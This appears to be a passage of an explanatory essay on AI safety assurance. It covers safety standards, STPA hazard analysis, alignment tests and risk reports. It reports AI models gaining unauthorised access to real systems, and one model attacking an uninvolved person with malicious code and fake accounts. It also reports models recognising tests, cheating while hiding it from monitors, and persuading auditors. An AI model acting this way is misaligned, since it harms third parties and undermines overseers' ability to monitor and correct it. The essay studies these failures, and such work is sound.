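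Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. This figure does not show how serious the disagreements were or whether the clinicians were right. A safety case would need a separate limit on harmful errors and a rule for returning to closer supervision if the system exceeds that limit. The account in ASCO AI in Oncology defines the first two stages by patient numbers and gives no such limit.

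The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) does create other obligations, including that Nolla Health must have an effective plan to monitor and reduce known and potential risks. The company may not use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm, and all parties must sign any change to the safety protocol. The agreement is explicitly not a state endorsement. Utah also cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system might count as a medical device needing federal review.

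On 24 November, the same office published a draft law on clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a review would count as "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluated the specific output for that patient before the patient received it. The pilot's first stage appears to meet that definition, but its second and third do not.

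### What the main standards require

Four documents are especially relevant to a driverless car and its learned components.

| Document | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary US standard; third edition 2023 | A safety case for the whole autonomous product, with independent assessment and safety performance indicators |
| ISO 21448 | International standard since 2022 | A process for reducing risk from limited performance and foreseeable misuse, including monitoring in use |
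| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, 2024 | Safety requirements, data, testing, an assurance argument and monitoring for AI in road vehicles |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, 2024 | Guidance on using AI in safety functions, without binding requirements |

UL 4600 comes closest to requiring the kind of safety case described here. It lists many topics a maker must consider, but it does not prescribe a single test or acceptable crash rate. A maker can therefore conform to it and still face a dispute about whether the risk is tolerable.

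Under ISO 21448, engineers test known dangerous scenarios, then look for unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk. Borg and colleagues found that this process worked well alongside AMLAS, because ISO 21448 covers the whole system and AMLAS covers the evidence for its learned component. ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate attacks, and a separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific about AI, but a publicly available specification is an interim document that ISO must eventually convert into another kind of standard or withdraw. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has even less force because a technical report only provides information. It groups AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them, and includes a class for which no adequate set of methods is yet available. ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC TS 22440 to add requirements.

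Borg and colleagues point out that standards such as ISO 21448 leave each organisation to decide how to collect its evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient. The driverless car's maker would still have to justify the 1 per cent in claim 3, and an assessor would still have to notice that the tests involved the wrong people.

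## Do these methods work for general-purpose models and agents?

An assessor can challenge the 1 per cent in claim 3 because everyone agrees what a backup brake is for. A large language model has no such agreed purpose. One person uses it to draft a letter to a landlord, while a hospital builds the same model into software that summarises patients' notes, and its developer specified neither use. Agents add risk because they also act, for example by running programs or booking travel.

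### What changes when a system has no single purpose

Szajnfarber and colleagues' distinction between purpose-built systems and generative AI tools shows which of the earlier methods work less well for general-purpose models. Developers can freeze and test a drone's learned component before delivery, but freezing a language model's parameters achieves less because the model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the web pages it reads and the tools it can use, which keep changing after the test. Vaid's experiments showed that an agent's behaviour can also depend on its teammates. Physics dampens a drone's mistakes but not an agent's, so a mistaken command to delete a file takes effect at once, and the person who gave the command may have had no training.

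A general-purpose model also has no natural operational design domain. A carmaker can limit a self-driving car to certain streets in daylight and program it to stop outside those conditions. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a list of permitted requests, but a list short enough to test would remove most of the reason for using a general-purpose model.

Engineers can't agree on what counts as a demand unless the system has a defined job. The pedestrian detector's target came from dividing a tolerated collision rate by the rate of demands. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the definition of a demand matters for an agent. The company found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. It first identified three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts in which it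 thought a model could have had internet access. It then found a fourth that this search had missed, and a scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

| What counts as an occasion for harm | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the first search | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged in the wider scan for signs of internet access | 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
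| All transcripts in the wider scan | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 2,500 times the lowest, although the incidents are nearly the same. For the car, an engineer who picked the wrong divisor would have to justify counting an empty street as a demand.

Harm can also come from competent behaviour. An agent that finds weaknesses in software works equally well whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them. Analysts using STPA could list this hazard, but the safe and unsafe cases differ only in the user's intentions, which the system usually cannot measure.

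How serious these problems are depends on how much of the system is AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range from machines that use AI only for perception to general models with almost nothing around them.

| Type of system | How well engineers can define its job | How they can check the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional machine with some AI, such as a driverless car | Well | Runtime monitors, some of which may need AI |
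| System built for one purpose that AI makes possible, such as logistics | Well enough to list hazards and set targets | External checks designed around those hazards |
| General model with a thin layer of software around it | The purpose is known, but the model brings its own general faults | Usually more AI, though ordinary software can check some outputs |
| General model with instructions and tools, used as an agent | Poorly | It is hard even to specify a correct result |

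A company can move its system up this table by giving it a narrower job. Suppose a railway uses a language model to turn passengers' questions into timetable searches. It gives the model no other tools, and ordinary software checks every train in the answer against the timetable. Although the model is still general-purpose, the system does only one job, so its engineers can list the hazards and set targets much as the car's engineers did.

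### A hazard analysis of an AI company and its agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* also narrows its scope before starting the analysis. It considers an imaginary AI company whose developers do research with an agent that writes code, runs experiments and browses the web. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. The analysis covers the whole company, including the developers, the security team, the human auditors and the monitoring software.

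The 18 hazards came from an assumed list of threats, not from STPA. The study prints four of them and follows one, in which the agent sends confidential data to outsiders. STPA's contribution was to identify which commands within the company could lead to that hazard, and why someone might give or omit them. Three of the resulting scenarios are:

- The security team detects a leak but delays shutting the agent down, because a research deadline is close and the team lacks the authority to overrule the research managers.
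- Software sends a command to erase the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug stops the erasure and nothing reports that it failed.
- An auditor approves dangerous work because the agent has persuaded them that it is harmless.

Only the memory failure involves a broken part. Researchers had earlier sketched a safety case for the same situation, without trying to be exhaustive, and the STPA study identified human and organisational causes that a full version would need to address. The study also links each unsafe command to its hazards, so if the company later changes the auditors' role, its engineers can see which parts of the safety case to revise. In 2025, AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic method of finding hazards.

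One researcher did this demonstration on paper. Nobody applied a second method to the same company, and the researcher accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The analysis also started with a ready-made list of hazards, so it doesn't show whether STPA can find the hazards of a general-purpose model. The method worked here because the company had a known set of controllers and the researcher chose one loss to prevent, whereas a public chatbot with millions of users has no such limits.

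The effort required is probably not the main obstacle. The study cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of online services. They found defects, and Google estimated that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI?

Alignment here means training a model to reliably act as people intend and respect the limits they set. Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem". In October 2025 they urged developers and governments to stop pursuing it and to engineer systems that use AI safely.

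Bloomfield and Rushby note that a language model produces true and false statements by the same process, and that developers then train it to suppress the harmful and useless ones. They expect this training to leave "huge numbers of individually rare defects". Testing is worst at finding defects of this kind, as Littlewood and Strigini showed for ordinary software. An external check can guard against them without identifying each one, provided that it can detect a dangerous output. Their slogan is stronger than their position, though, because they also describe improvements inside the model as welcome and necessary, but not enough for a system people have to depend on.

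One reply is that external checks get weaker as models become more capable and general. A car's monitor can compare the distance to an obstacle with the car's stopping distance, but a monitor for an agent that has written 10,000 lines of code has to assess what the code will do. A simpler model may be unable to analyse the code, and an equally capable one may share the agent's faults. Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. They accept that checking a general-purpose system will probably involve more AI, and that for many tasks people recognise a good result only when they see it.

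Another reply is that training shapes behaviour that no outside check can cover. Software can stop an agent from transferring money without permission, but it can't easily tell whether an agent advising a customer on a loan left out a fact that would have changed the customer's mind. Whether the agent mentions that fact depends largely on how its developers trained it.

Someone could accept both replies and still agree with Bloomfield and Rushby about assurance, because training might make a model much safer without giving anyone justified confidence that it is safe. The dispute is therefore about evidence, particularly whether tests of a trained model predict what it will do in use.

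### Do tests predict how a model will behave?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the test, and used fake accounts to pressure that person. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

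Tests reported by AISI in April had given a partial warning. When sabotage of a research task was already under way, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, continued it 7 per cent of the time. AISI advised caution about the results because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover few kinds of misconduct.

During the July exercise, Mythos 5 described its real target as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this factual error explained its conduct. The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real, uninvolved person. They then had the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it directly about the target.

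With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

This is a problem for Leveson's control-loop account of accidents, which would lead engineers to improve the feedback, because better information changed the model's answers but not its actions. The explicit prohibition worked far better than the facts did, but it still failed in 12 per cent of cases, a rate engineers would not accept in a brake.

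Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason that models gave for their conclusions about the target, all of which favoured the view that it was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, but their evidence is indirect because they had no detailed information about the training.

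Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap in three models. Even so, a questionnaire is poor evidence about conduct, because an answer that both safe and unsafe models give scores close to zero on the measure discussed in *Assurance 2.0*.

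Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a clearly stated target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model stopped before doing so, they looked in its written reasoning for the reasons it gave.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
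|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
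| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 per cent | Practical obstacles |

The two models recorded zeros for different reasons. GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because the attack looked difficult, so it might go further where the attack is easier. Opus 5.5 stopped mainly because the attack was out of bounds. By the 3/*n* rule, its 300 clean runs support an upper limit of 1 per cent. But those runs were three attempts at each of 100 exercises. If the model always responds to an exercise in the same way, only 100 of the runs count as independent, and the limit is 3 per cent.

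Either limit applies to real use only if the model behaves there as it does in tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs, and newer Claude models did so much more often. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of tests and mistakes 1 per cent of real tasks for tests. If it behaves perfectly whenever it identifies a task as a test, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of other cases, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5 per cent. The rate in real use would be 9.9 per cent, about 20 times higher.

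Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model that treats its surroundings as simulated may attack more readily in a test than it would in use. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend taking misconduct seriously even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5 described its surroundings this way while attacking a real person, and OpenAI has found signs of the same belief in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic.

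AISI cannot say whether the newer Claude models are better aligned or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point. For now, these tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Disguising the tests better would help to settle whether the models are better aligned, but that is getting harder. In another experiment, AISI put an agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where it was running, but the agent still identified the institute by name.

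### What the incidents mean for outside checks and for training

The July incident supports Bloomfield and Rushby in one respect, because a model without an internet connection could not have reached the person it targeted, however badly its developers had trained it. AISI (2026) has since concluded that test environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected".

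But barriers need good engineering too. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Complete isolation is also impossible for an agent that has to book travel or maintain software on the internet.

The evidence on monitoring supports the reply that checks weaken. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's conclusion that its own automated monitor would probably have missed one of those four incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. The models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. A monitor that relies on a model's explanation can therefore be misled by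 errors in that explanation. A simpler barrier that blocks every connection outside a permitted network doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't use explanations. The reply is therefore stronger for checks that have to judge the quality or purpose of an agent's work than for those that only need a simple rule about actions.

Training matters even when such a barrier exists, just as the quality of a car's primary network matters even with a fallback. Suppose a barrier fails on one attempt in 1,000. A model that makes an attempt in 60 per cent of runs would get past it in 60 runs out of 100,000, while one that makes an attempt in 1 per cent of runs would do so in one. Training that reduces attempts this much would not guarantee safety, but it would make breaches 60 times rarer.

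The calculation treats the barrier's failures as independent of the model, but an agent that treats the barrier as an obstacle to its task may try one approach after another to get past it, and a more capable agent will try better ones. The comparison with the car does not account for this, because pedestrians do not look for the conditions in which the brakes fail. Engineers would have to test the barrier against persistent attempts by a model at least as capable as the one it will contain.

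### A low-risk judgement based on limited capability

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, much as a safety case would. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment.

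METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

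The judgement gives little support to either side of the dispute. If the models were safe mainly because they could not do enough damage, neither their training nor the checks around them had yet done much to make them safe. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions when Anthropic read the review before publication.

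Limited capability is a legitimate basis for a safety claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on it in assessing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Similarly, a maker could reasonably argue that a vehicle is safe in a car park because its motor cannot exceed walking pace. That argument fails once someone fits a stronger motor, and AI developers release stronger models every few months.

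There are signs that this support is weakening. METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. This also weakens one of Bloomfield and Rushby's planning assumptions. In 2025 they wanted research to focus on systems only slightly more powerful than those of the day, and regarded the dangers of much more general AI as remote.

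A claim about what a model cannot do also depends on how testers measure its capabilities. AISI has found that agents' measured capability changes when they can use more computing power during a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it thinks, that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models might recognise tests more often than it has noticed. A model that behaves differently under test could therefore distort the evidence for the capability argument as well as the results of alignment tests.

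Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that others can cleanly verify or refute. Anthropic's eight claims are more structured than this suggests, but some of their wording is hard to test. One is that catastrophic harm from undetected, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An engineer could not derive from that phrase an indicator like the one for the pedestrian detector, where four misses in 42 days would trigger a reassessment.

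Access to the evidence is also a problem. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers progress faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions but cannot repeat much of the reasoning. SMIRK's safety case, by contrast, is published, so anyone can find the inconsistent limit in it.

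A developer could make a capability claim easier to check without publishing commercial secrets by stating which harmful tasks the model cannot complete, how much computing power and expert help testers used trying to make it complete them, and what result from a later model would show that the claim no longer holds. The developer would also have to name the safeguard that takes over at that point and give evidence that it works against the more capable model.
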